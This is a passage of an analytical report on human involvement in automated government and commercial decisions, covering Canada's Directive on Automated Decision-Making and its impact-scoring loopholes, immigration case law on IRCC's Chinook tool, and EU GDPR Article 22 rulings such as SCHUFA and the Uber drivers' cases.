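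National security systems are exempt as well, but under the guide, departments that use them for administrative decisions should follow every requirement they can without harming security. A department within scope can also apply to a government-wide review board for an exception. It has to name the requirement and explain why it cannot comply. The guide does not exclude any requirement from exceptions, including the one for a human decision.

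### The questionnaire

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions about the department's safeguards, worth up to 77 points. The Government of Canada divides the risk questions as follows.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients' vulnerability, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
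| System | What it does, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its results, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and so on, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, quality | 16 | 55 |

The department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score, then converts it to a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

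Although the levels are called impact levels, the questions about data carry more points than the questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would score 52 points, or 31%. Adding the maximum for the type of decision would bring it to 60 points, or 36%, which is still Level II. It would need about 27 more points from the other four areas before a person had to make the final decision. A disability benefit system would probably get many of those points because it handles medical records. But a system that used little personal data could seriously harm people and still score too low to require a person to make the final decision.

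This is a defensible way to measure a project's overall risk, since bad data and models that can't be explained do cause wrong decisions. It is less convincing as a way to decide who gets a human decision, because the reasons for having one, such as severe or irreversible harm to the individual, account for less than a third of the available points.

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A team that has never found out how long the effects of a wrong refusal last gets the same score as a team that has established that they are brief.

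Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the developers built. They publish the final version on the government's open data portal. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### A system that scores 90

If a department's safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Below that threshold, the safeguards don't affect the score. With 77 points available, a department needs at least 62 to qualify for the deduction.

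Suppose that the agency's benefit system has a raw score of 90.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 90 | 90 |
| Deduction | None | 13.5 |
| Current score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53% | 45% |
| Impact level | III | II |
| Final decision | A person must make it | The system may make it alone |

One point of mitigation removes the requirement that an officer make the final decision. The same can happen to any system with a raw score between about 51% and 59%, roughly a third of the Level III range.

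Giving departments credit for safeguards has some merit. A department that has tested its data for bias, keeps an audit trail and offers a quick appeal has made errors less likely and easier to undo. Departments would have less reason to take these steps if the tool did not count them. The officer's involvement is also not certain to help, as Kleinberg and co-authors' work on bail suggests. A well-tested system with a good appeal process might well treat claimants better than a badly tested one whose results an officer signs.

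The deduction is the same whichever safeguards earn the points. Mitigation points come from consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department can lose all 10 points for consultation and still reach 62, because the remaining questions are worth 67. Removing names from stored data earns credit under privacy, but it would not help the warehouse worker, whose problem is that the system has the wrong person's employment record. The deduction lowers the score from 53% to 45%, but no safeguard reduces what she loses if the refusal stands.

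The deduction also seems to conflict with another passage in the official instructions, although the two rules are consistent when read strictly. The directive prescribes safeguards for each level, and the Government of Canada states that carrying these out "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level, so a department that already has its result cannot lower the level simply by hiring a reviewer and training its staff.

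But every department does complete a second assessment, just before launch. By then it may have introduced recourse, data checks and explanations for clients, partly because the directive required them. The mitigation questions cover such measures, and the instructions do not require departments to leave out the ones they were obliged to take. So a system could start at Level III, where a human decision is one of the required safeguards, and drop to Level II, where it is not required, because the department had adopted the other safeguards.

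A simple fix would be to let mitigation reduce the other duties but base the human-decision rule on the raw score, or on the impact questions alone. Departments would still have an incentive to improve their systems, and an officer would still make the final decision in the worker's case.

### What each level requires

The 2023 text scales its main requirements as follows.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
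|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None in the individual decision | None in the individual decision | Specific points for human intervention; a person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | The same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of common results | An individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
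| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | None | Documentation on design and functions | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments have to test for bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, consult their lawyers and tell clients about any recourse. From Level II up, they also have to analyse how the system's effects differ by gender, disability and other factors.

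The directive requires a human in the loop at Levels III and IV. At Levels I and II it allows full automation, and the 2023 text does not require a human on the loop who could stop an individual decision. If the worker's agency ran a Level II system, she would receive a notice that software was involved and an explanation of the refusal, but a person might not consider her case until she appealed.

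At the upper levels, a human must make the final decision on approvals as well as refusals. An agency with a Level III system could not pay the easy claims automatically and send only the doubtful ones to an officer, even though a wrong payment usually harms the claimant less than a wrong refusal. By contrast, the directive requires an agency to explain a decision to an individual client only when it goes against them. Limiting the human-decision rule in the same way would have given officers more time for the cases in which claimants stand to lose something.

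The rule also gives much more detail on where in the process the person acts than on what the person does. It does not define "specific human intervention points", set a minimum time per file, or require the officer to look at anything other than the system's output. An officer who signs four hundred refusals a day without reading them would comply, at least on paper. The training requirement comes closest to addressing this, because departments must equip staff to "review, explain and oversee" the system's operations. Whether Canadian courts accept such an officer's decision as a human one, particularly in immigration cases, is a separate question.

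Peer review is the main outside check on the scoring. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers start by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant work experience, although the department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. The guide suggests one to three months for the review.

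The review could catch a department that had rated its system's impact too low, but the reviewers are not fully independent. The department chooses them and may pay them, and the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department has to manage. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons, and it can publish a summary instead of the full report.

Level I systems need no peer review, so nobody outside the department has to check the answers that put a system there. A system with a raw score of 47 (28%) belongs in Level II, but if the department awards itself 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 40 (24%) and the system moves to Level I. The system then no longer needs a reviewer, who would have checked whether the department deserved those points. For systems at Level II and above, the 2023 text also let departments publish the specifications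 in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Journal review would test the design but not necessarily the questionnaire answers.

### From the 2023 text to the 2025 amendments

Amendments in April 2023 widened the directive. The Government of Canada's 2021 text covered only services to people outside government, which left out, for example, software that screened employees for promotion. The amendments also added or strengthened duties on explanations, bias testing, data governance and peer review. Older systems had until April 25, 2024 to meet the new duties.

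The next amendments took effect on June 24, 2025. The government's summary lists more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Departments must now approve their impact assessments each time they review them, while the 2023 text only required them to review and update the assessments. The questionnaire is also more detailed, with 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version.

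Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, a law firm's survey of Canadian rules, describes the amended duties towards clients. Departments must give notice before a system makes or assists a decision, publish an explanation of how the tool works, and explain to clients how and why they reached the decision. They must also document the system's assessments as well as its decisions, whereas the 2023 text mentioned only decisions. This could be the most useful change for the warehouse worker. The refusal was the officer's decision, but the 78 was an assessment, and a record of it would help her show where the error came from.

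Systems that predate the amendments had a one-year transition period. It ended on June 24, 2026, according to Etemad, so the amended directive now applies to both old and new systems.

The consultation draft for these amendments went further on human control. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the draft alongside the 2023 text. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat invited comments on the draft until January 8, 2025, through its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. The draft kept the line between Levels II and III but proposed three changes to what people would do on either side of it.

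At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. That would have put a human on the loop wherever the directive did not already require one in the loop. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override those as well. Unlike the 2023 text, this wording describes a task, and an officer who signed without reading would have failed to perform it.

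The third proposal was to require departments to record each time a person overrode a decision or assessment, along with clients' complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use the findings to identify and correct problems. The 2023 text required departments to monitor outcomes, but outcomes alone do not show what reviewers contributed. If officers changed 1 refusal in 10,000, a department would need to find out whether the system was excellent or the officers had stopped checking its decisions. Without a record of overrides, the department might not notice how rarely officers changed a refusal.

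The draft also proposed that the individual explanation cover how officers had used the system's output. A claimant who learned that the officer had relied on the score alone would know much better what to challenge. The draft would have dropped both the requirement to release the government's own source code and the option of publishing in a journal instead of consulting experts.

Officials changed this draft before adoption, so it may not match the rule in force. The numbering shows that changes were made, since the duty to consult lawyers was subsection 6.3.10 in the draft and is 6.3.12 in the directive that departments now follow. The government's summary of the adopted changes mentions stronger monitoring but doesn't mention overrides or a general power to make them. Its current instructions for the questionnaire confirm that the extent of human involvement still rises with the impact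 level.

### Who can enforce it

Under the 2023 text, a department that breaks the directive faces any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. That Act governs how the federal government manages its money and organisation. The text refers to a general compliance framework with separate consequences for institutions and individuals, so a responsible official could face consequences personally. The text sets no fixed penalty and provides no compensation for clients. The 2024 draft proposed deleting the section on consequences, though the general framework would presumably still have applied.

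The Office of the Chief Information Officer, within the Treasury Board Secretariat, handles day-to-day supervision. It also maintains the questionnaire and helps departments complete it, so it knows the systems well but may have to criticise an assessment that its own staff advised on. The Treasury Board's strongest power applies before launch. Under the 2023 text, a Level IV system cannot operate without the Board's approval, while the department's own deputy head approves a Level III system. The 15% deduction moves a system with a raw score of 80% from Level IV to Level III, where a person still makes the final decision but the Board's ministers no longer have to approve the system.

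Canada's directive requires a department that uses proprietary software to secure the government's right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. A supplier who has accepted those terms cannot refuse an audit by claiming that the algorithm is a trade secret.

The directive creates no new appeal for people affected by the decisions. Departments must tell them about existing recourse, which may be an internal review, a tribunal or judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted fairly and reasonably. In seeking recourse, a claimant can look up the system's level in the published assessment and compare what the directive requires at that level with what happened to her.

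According to Mondaq, government policies of this kind are not legally binding, but a court may consider them when it judges whether a decision was reasonable, and a breach could count against the department. So if a Level III system refused the warehouse worker's claim without an officer's involvement, the breach alone would not be enough to have the refusal set aside. She would have to persuade the court that the lack of an officer made the decision unreasonable or unfair.

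## When has a human really decided? Canadian practice and case law

If the warehouse worker took her refusal to a Canadian court, most of the precedents would come from immigration law. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used machine learning in processing applications since 2018. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. The department regularly tells critics that an officer makes every refusal, and applicants have gone to court to ask what that officer actually did.

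### Before the officer decides

IRCC first sorts overseas visitor visa applications using "if-then" rules, generated by models trained on officers' past decisions. An application that fits the rules for a straightforward case gets automatic approval on eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the visa's conditions. An officer still deals with admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records and security. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, dates the first models to 2018, for applicants from China and India. IRCC added one for all other countries in 2022. It has similar tools for spouses and partners of Canadian residents, and for visitors who want to stay longer.

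Files that the tool does not approve go to an officer for a full assessment. Software may attach a note summarising basic facts about the applicant so that the officer does not have to search the database for them. Since 2023 a separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool (ITAT), has looked for patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud, such as forged documents. IRCC uses the patterns to pick out new applications for extra checks.

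The officer may then open the file in Chinook, the tool that has caused most of the litigation. IRCC piloted it in 2018 and launched it in 2019, according to *Aye-Aye to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. It runs in Microsoft Excel and shows in one place what the department's main database spreads over several screens. One module sorts an applicant's details into columns such as age and marital status. In another, the officer records the decision and can choose pre-written reasons for refusal and adapt them to the applicant.

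IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that Chinook also shows alerts called "indicators", which experienced officers enter to warn colleagues about a trend or a particular concern. Some keywords flag favourable factors, such as a wedding or conference that calls for quick processing. IRCC found that Chinook made processing 18–30% more efficient in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020. It attributes the gain to fewer delays from slow systems and connections, and denies that officers review files less thoroughly.

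IRCC also insists that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. It seems right about the AI. Even Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal blog post that is sceptical about how much the government discloses, doubts that Chinook counts as AI. But a spreadsheet without AI can still influence an officer through what it shows on the first screen and what it leaves in an attachment. Chinook's stock reasons also make refusals in particular easier to write up, since approvals seldom need explaining.

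The Canadian directive on automated decisions applies whether or not a tool uses AI, so whether Chinook needs an impact assessment does not depend on whether it is called AI. IRCC agreed to do one after two reports from the committee. Its February 2024 briefing still gave fall 2023 as the expected completion date.

### Tools that may approve but not refuse

None of IRCC's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it, a limit set by the department's own policy. The department says section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows automated systems to make decisions, and that it has chosen to use them mainly for favourable ones.

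The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken refusal may keep a couple apart for a year, while a mistaken approval does the applicant no harm. Unlike the directive's rule for its upper levels, the policy also directs officers' time to cases where applicants have something to lose.

However, even if a tool can only approve applications, an officer still learns something when it doesn't approve one. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a visa, and officers who read every file would refuse 200 of them. The tool approves 500 applications, including 10 that officers would have refused. The officers then see the remaining 500, which include the other 190 they would have refused.

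| | Files | Officers would refuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Approved by the tool | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Sent to officers | 500 | 190 | 38% |

No file carries a warning, but an officer who used to refuse one applicant in five now has reason to refuse nearly two in five. After months on that queue, an officer may come to expect a refusal before opening the file. Officers who know how the sorting works might also count the lack of an automated approval against an applicant. That would be a mistake, even though such files are worse on average. The tool did not approve the application because of something in it, perhaps a limited travel history, which the officer will see anyway. Counting the missing approval too would count the same weakness twice.

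IRCC knows about this risk and trains officers to understand that an application may deserve approval even though the tool did not approve it. With ITAT, it also does not share the program's output directly with the officers who decide. A two-step process with a human in the loop is meant to stop officers from refusing an application simply because a system flagged it. Keeping the flag from officers is probably a stronger protection than training, because it does not require them to resist a suspicion they already have.

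The triage tool is harder to hide. In *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, Prehar, an immigration lawyer, describes a chart that a lawyer obtained through an access-to-information request. It divides applications into low, medium and high complexity. The low group appears to get automatic approval on eligibility, and officers review the rest. Prehar objects that nobody outside IRCC knows the basis for the groups, and that the sorting is an interim decision that forms part of the final one. The groups are labelled by complexity, but IRCC's strategy describes the favoured files as "straightforward, low-risk", so an officer can infer that the others carry more risk.

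So a file that the tool did not approve carries no mark when it reaches the officer, even though the tool has already sorted it. IRCC could test whether this makes refusals more likely by giving the same files to two groups of officers, telling only one group that the tool had not approved the files, and comparing the refusal rates.

### *Haghshenas*: an officer decided

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied in October 2021 for a work permit to start a business installing and servicing lifts and escalators in Canada. Five months later an officer at the embassy in Ankara refused his application. The officer thought the projected profits were speculative because Haghshenas had shown no evidence of clients, and noted that the business plan budgeted for an office but not a warehouse. Haghshenas asked the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge reviews the officer's decision but does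 not decide the application afresh. Among other things, he argued that Chinook had replaced human input with machine learning, and that no decision made with it could be reasonable until the department explained how the software affected outcomes.

The Federal Court (2023) dismissed the case. Justice Henry Brown's reasoning on the software takes three steps.

1. The evidence was that a visa officer made the decision, although artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input.
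2. On judicial review, a court looks at the record and the decision and asks whether the process was fair and the result reasonable.
3. A reasonable decision therefore stands and an unreasonable one falls, whether or not anyone used AI. "To hold otherwise would elevate process over substance."

The first step relies on the officer's position in the loop, which does not establish how much the officer contributed. This was Haghshenas's complaint. Under European data protection law, by contrast, the test is whether a person's involvement was meaningful. Fasken's bulletin notes that Canadian courts may yet have to decide how much human input makes a decision "human-made".

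The third step works for reasonableness, since good reasons remain good however the officer arrived at them. It works less well for procedural fairness, which concerns the process itself. On fairness, Brown reasoned separately that foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada, so visa applicants are entitled to only a low level of it. This limits the case's reach, because someone like the warehouse worker, who claims a benefit that the law grants to anyone who meets its conditions, could ask for more fairness than a visa applicant.

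According to Prehar, nobody briefed the court on how Chinook works, and the government's written arguments did not contest what Haghshenas said about it. The leading Canadian judgment on AI in official decisions therefore concerns a program that, according to the department, contains no AI. In its 2024 briefing, IRCC complains that judges keep linking Chinook to AI, but it also cites *Haghshenas* with approval.

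Two months later, in *Raja*, another work permit applicant argued that Chinook let officers generate notes in a fraction of the usual time without properly assessing the application. The court said he had no evidence that the tool had made the officer overlook anything. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude that courts can still scrutinize software after *Haghshenas*, but that an applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error in their own case.

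### *Mehrara*: what an applicant may learn about the tool

Fatemah Mehrara tried to make that connection after an officer refused her a study permit. She had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and had a place on a management course at Royal Roads University in British Columbia. The officer doubted that the course was a logical step in her career and that she would return home. According to the file, the officer had processed her application with "Chinook 3+".

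Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning that she had let it dictate a judgment that the law left to her. They also wanted the court to drop, at least in Chinook cases, the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. In support, they filed a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the department's use of automation.

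The Federal Court (2024) called the fettering argument speculative. Mehrara's lawyers had estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the file, but the estimate rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. Justice Battista also kept the presumption, reasoning that without it officers would have to list and analyse every document in every file. He added that the presumption should not be hard for applicants to rebut when the reasons omit important evidence, since a court can see the omission for itself.

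The lawyers had also asked for the material that Chinook produced while the officer worked on the file. Normally an applicant would ask the court to order the government to hand it over, but they considered this pointless because the department does not keep it. Battista dealt with the request anyway, and rejected it item by item:

- **Working notes.** They record an officer's thoughts, which are at most marginally relevant, because a court reviews the reasons that the officer gave.
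- **The spreadsheet.** Apart from the notes and risk indicators, it only rearranged information that was already in the main database.
- **Risk indicators.** Battista accepted that patterns from ITAT could introduce bias if they found their way into Chinook. But there was evidence of a barrier between the two, and nobody had flagged Mehrara's file.

The officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. This helped the government, because an indicator she did not understand was unlikely to have influenced her. But it also raises doubts about her training, since IRCC's briefing describes the indicators as a way to notify officers of trends.

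Mehrara still won. The officer reasoned that Mehrara's ties to Iran were weaker because her son would travel with her, but did not explain why it did not matter that her husband was staying behind. The officer also questioned the logic of the course without answering Mehrara's detailed account of how it would help her run a workshop. These are ordinary failings, and the court would have set the refusal aside even if the officer had worked on paper.

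Administrative Law Matters says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology, and suggests that critics use access-to-information requests and push for changes to the law instead. Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must prove the tool affected the outcome, but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

Battista warned that systematically deleting what Chinook generates is not best practice. The department says it does so for privacy, because storing the material would create another database of personal information. That is a fair reason not to keep copies of applicants' details, but it does not rule out logging which documents the officer opened and for how long. Such a log would contain little about the applicant and would come much closer to showing whether a person had considered the case.

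### Stock phrases and a truncated view

Applicants who succeed tend to challenge the officer's reasons. In *Safarian*, decided in 2023, the officer's notes on a study permit application consisted largely of boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Sébastien Grammond held that stock phrases are acceptable if the court can tell that the officer considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because the reasons made no sense in light of the record.

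Grammond decided *Khosravi* in the same week. The applicant had explained her change of career in some detail, but the officer's reasons did not respond to her explanation. Grammond set aside that refusal too, and wrote that a decision "may well be unreasonable" if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application". Lawyers often cite this sentence, but he said he did not know whether Chinook had caused the problem. The officer might have skipped the study plan even without the software. No court in this line of cases has overturned a refusal because it found that Chinook had truncated the officer's view of the application.

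In November 2025, the same judge showed in *Juarez Lopez* how hard that would be to prove. The applicant, a Mexican logistics worker who wanted to take a diploma in personal fitness training, pointed out that the officer's reasons and the note about Chinook had the same time stamp. The Federal Court (2025) replied that a time stamp does not show how long the officer spent on the file, and found the evidence too weak "to suggest that the officer did not really make the decision". That wording leaves open that better evidence could succeed, so an officer's name on a refusal may not be conclusive proof that the officer made the decision.

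In practice, Canadian judges treat the reasons as the evidence that a person decided. They can apply this test without access to the software, and it detects when an officer ignored the study plan, whether because of Chinook, fatigue or prejudice. But it would not detect an officer who never opened the plan and happened to select a stock reason that fitted.

It also depends on careless reasons being recognisable. Boilerplate revealed the officer's carelessness in *Safarian*, but a language model could write a refusal that mentions the applicant's workshop, husband and degree even if no officer had thought about any of them. IRCC forbids the use of generative AI to support decisions on applications. That ban matters a great deal because the department gave its staff an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis in early 2026.

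Winning in court does not guarantee a more careful review either. The court usually sends the application back to the department for a new decision. A lawyer named Koltun told the radio station CJME about a client, an Afghan refugee, who won because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. The department then refused the application again, copying and pasting its reasons from the first refusal and repeating the mistake. The client went back to court and, after a year and a half, still had no hearing date.

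### The lawyers and the department

Lawyers blame automation for a surge in immigration cases at the Federal Court. A department spokesperson told CJME that no single factor explains the surge and pointed to the number of applications, which exceeds the places available. Both accounts could be true, since officers also have less time for each application when there are more of them.

Bellissimo (2026), whose firm represented the applicant in *Juarez Lopez*, argues in *Drawing the Line* that what matters is whether a tool influences an officer's reasoning, not whether it counts as AI, and that routing, risk indicators, summaries and refusal templates can all have that influence. No statute deals specifically with such tools in immigration. Independent audits are limited, and the department often consults outsiders only after it has designed or launched a system.

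IRCC's fullest reply is its AI strategy, which it published in February 2026. The strategy promises to keep a human in the loop, to avoid "black box" models in decisions on applications, and never to let AI systems run unsupervised. It divides uses of AI into three tiers:

- **Everyday** uses carry low risk and include triaging applications and creating summaries.
- **Program** uses carry medium risk. They include spotting anomalies, recommending options to officers, and flagging simple files for a quick decision.
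- **Experimental** uses would carry high risk if the department adopted them. One example is a model that forecasts how immigration affects the economy.

Bellissimo welcomes the tiers as an admission that some tools influence decisions without making them. He also thinks it useful that IRCC has put its rule on refusals in writing, since the public can hold IRCC to that rule if the department ever wants to change it.

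The strategy's weak point is its lowest tier, everyday uses, which it describes as "not part of the decision-making process". This tier includes triage, which determines which applicants get quick approval and which face an officer's doubts. It also includes summaries for officers, which count as partial automation under the government's guide to the directive. The strategy's label matters less if IRCC completes an impact assessment for every automated system that supports officers' decisions, whether or not the system uses AI, as it says it does.

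### What outsiders can check

In November 2025 the federal government published its first AI Register, a list of 409 systems in 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted features such as a system's users, developer and stage of development, then coded the descriptions against a framework that covers the algorithm, the organisation around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. They also treated omissions as evidence. They did not observe anyone using the systems, so the study covers only how departments describe them.

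About 86.3% of the systems are for government employees, but these systems can still affect the public. A tool that only immigration officers use, for example, can affect every applicant. The register includes a border agency program called Fuzzy Search, which ranks possible matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether officers must search someone who is flagged or can treat the flag as a hint.

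The register has the same gap. Entries commonly state that a system saves time or that staff remain in charge, but rarely explain how departments train staff to recognise a wrong result. Many do not mention uncertainty, even for systems that classify or summarise and are bound to make mistakes. Das and colleagues argue that a register of this kind assigns responsibility to human decision-makers while hiding how the software shapes their decisions.

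A more charitable explanation is that the register is unfinished. The OECD's entry on it describes an early version that officials assembled from existing sources to gather feedback. This could explain thin entries, but probably not the absence of Chinook, which Das and colleagues could not find under that name. If Chinook is not AI, as IRCC maintains, it has no obvious place on an AI register, though a list of everything that shapes officers' decisions would have to include it.

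Outsiders should be able to learn more from impact assessments, because the directive requires departments to publish them. The assessment for the triage of overseas visitor visas has been on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* since January 2022, the same month IRCC updated the models. For its International Experience Canada work permit tool, IRCC also posted a peer review and an analysis of effects on different groups. IRCC says it has published more assessments than any other federal body.

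Canadian agencies have still published few assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 across all agencies in August 2024. Das and colleagues cite a tracking project at Western University that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. A missing assessment does not necessarily mean non-compliance, because the directive exempts some institutions and older systems, and many tools play no part in decisions about anyone. But an outsider who finds no assessment usually cannot tell whether the department was exempt, judged that the directive did not apply, or never did the assessment.

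## When a decision counts as solely automated

In *Haghshenas*, the Canadian court found it enough that a visa officer had made the decision. Under European data protection law, what the officer contributed also matters, because the main rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies only where no person was meaningfully involved. Article 22 binds banks and employers as well as public bodies.

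### The rule and its three exceptions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: automatically refusing an online credit application, and recruiting online without any human intervention.

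Although Article 22 is worded as a "right", it is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. The rule matters most to people who never learn that software turned them down.

An organisation may still let a system decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
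- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not repeat this list for decisions authorised by law, the kind a benefits agency would mostly make, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide the same rights. An organisation may use health, ethnicity and other sensitive data for any of these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. That limit would apply to the warehouse worker's claim because it includes medical reports.

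Article 22 therefore doesn't always require a human in the loop. A person can take part before the decision, in which case the article does not apply, or review it afterwards, if an exception allows the system to decide and the applicant asks.

### What a nominal reviewer is worth

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 online applications a month. If its software decides them alone, the lender must qualify for one of the three exceptions, tell applicants about the automation, and have staff ready to deal with challenges. Alternatively, it could pay someone to click "confirm" on every result, which would take about 28 hours a month at ten seconds a click.

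If those clicks counted as human involvement, Article 22 would not apply, and applicants would lose its prohibition and their right under it to have a person look at the case and to contest the result. The lender would still have other data protection duties, such as keeping the data accurate, but on this point applicants would be worse off than if the lender had openly left the decision to the software.

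In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines saying that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Having a reviewer rubber-stamp every score therefore does not exempt a decision from Article 22. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside because the applicant sees only a letter with someone's name at the bottom.

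### The score as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay what they owe. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the judgment, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

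If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no one to ask for an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA could explain it but said it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision generally could not explain it. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and a way of circumventing Article 22. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is too low.

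The court closed part of the gap by treating the score itself as the decision, without asking what the bank's employee did. On that reading, the decision is still solely automated if a person signs the refusal afterwards. The weak point is treating a score as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) considers it less clear that a score is a decision than that the article's other conditions were met, and notes how much the court relied on the German court's description of lending practice.

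The judgment also leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants is almost certainly covered, but one that refuses 60 might not be. Records of how often employees override the score therefore matter in court as well as for quality control, because under SCHUFA a high rate of agreement can show that the score was decisive, even if employees thought about every case.

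The warehouse worker could argue that her score of 78 was itself the decision if officers refuse nearly everyone who scores above 70. But the CJEU stressed that SCHUFA involved three parties, and that one company could explain the score while another made the final decision, whereas her agency can do both. Her more direct argument would be that the officer's involvement was not meaningful.

### What the person is owed by way of explanation

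In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU explained what that phrase requires.

The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

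That kind of explanation could have saved the warehouse worker months. If the agency had told her that her score would have been 41 without the three months of employment after her injury, she would have known at once that it had someone else's record.

An agency that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

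The GDPR guarantees this information only for automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. A nominal reviewer therefore helps a company more than the lender's example suggests, because a company that claims its reviewer is meaningful can also argue that it doesn't have to provide the information.

### Deactivated drivers

On April 4, 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. In one lawsuit, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

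The appeal court, however, found that Uber had not shown that the team's part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and none of them had spoken to the drivers. In the parallel cases, the court ordered the platforms to explain automated decisions, such as those about pay and the allocation of work.

The Dutch court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had played a part in the decisions. Canadian visa applicants, however, have to prove that a tool such as Chinook affected the result, even though the immigration department does not keep the tool's output. Putting the burden of proof on the company is fairer, because only the company knows how its reviewers work. It also makes a nominal reviewer a less reliable defence, because a company without records of the review may be unable to show that it was real.

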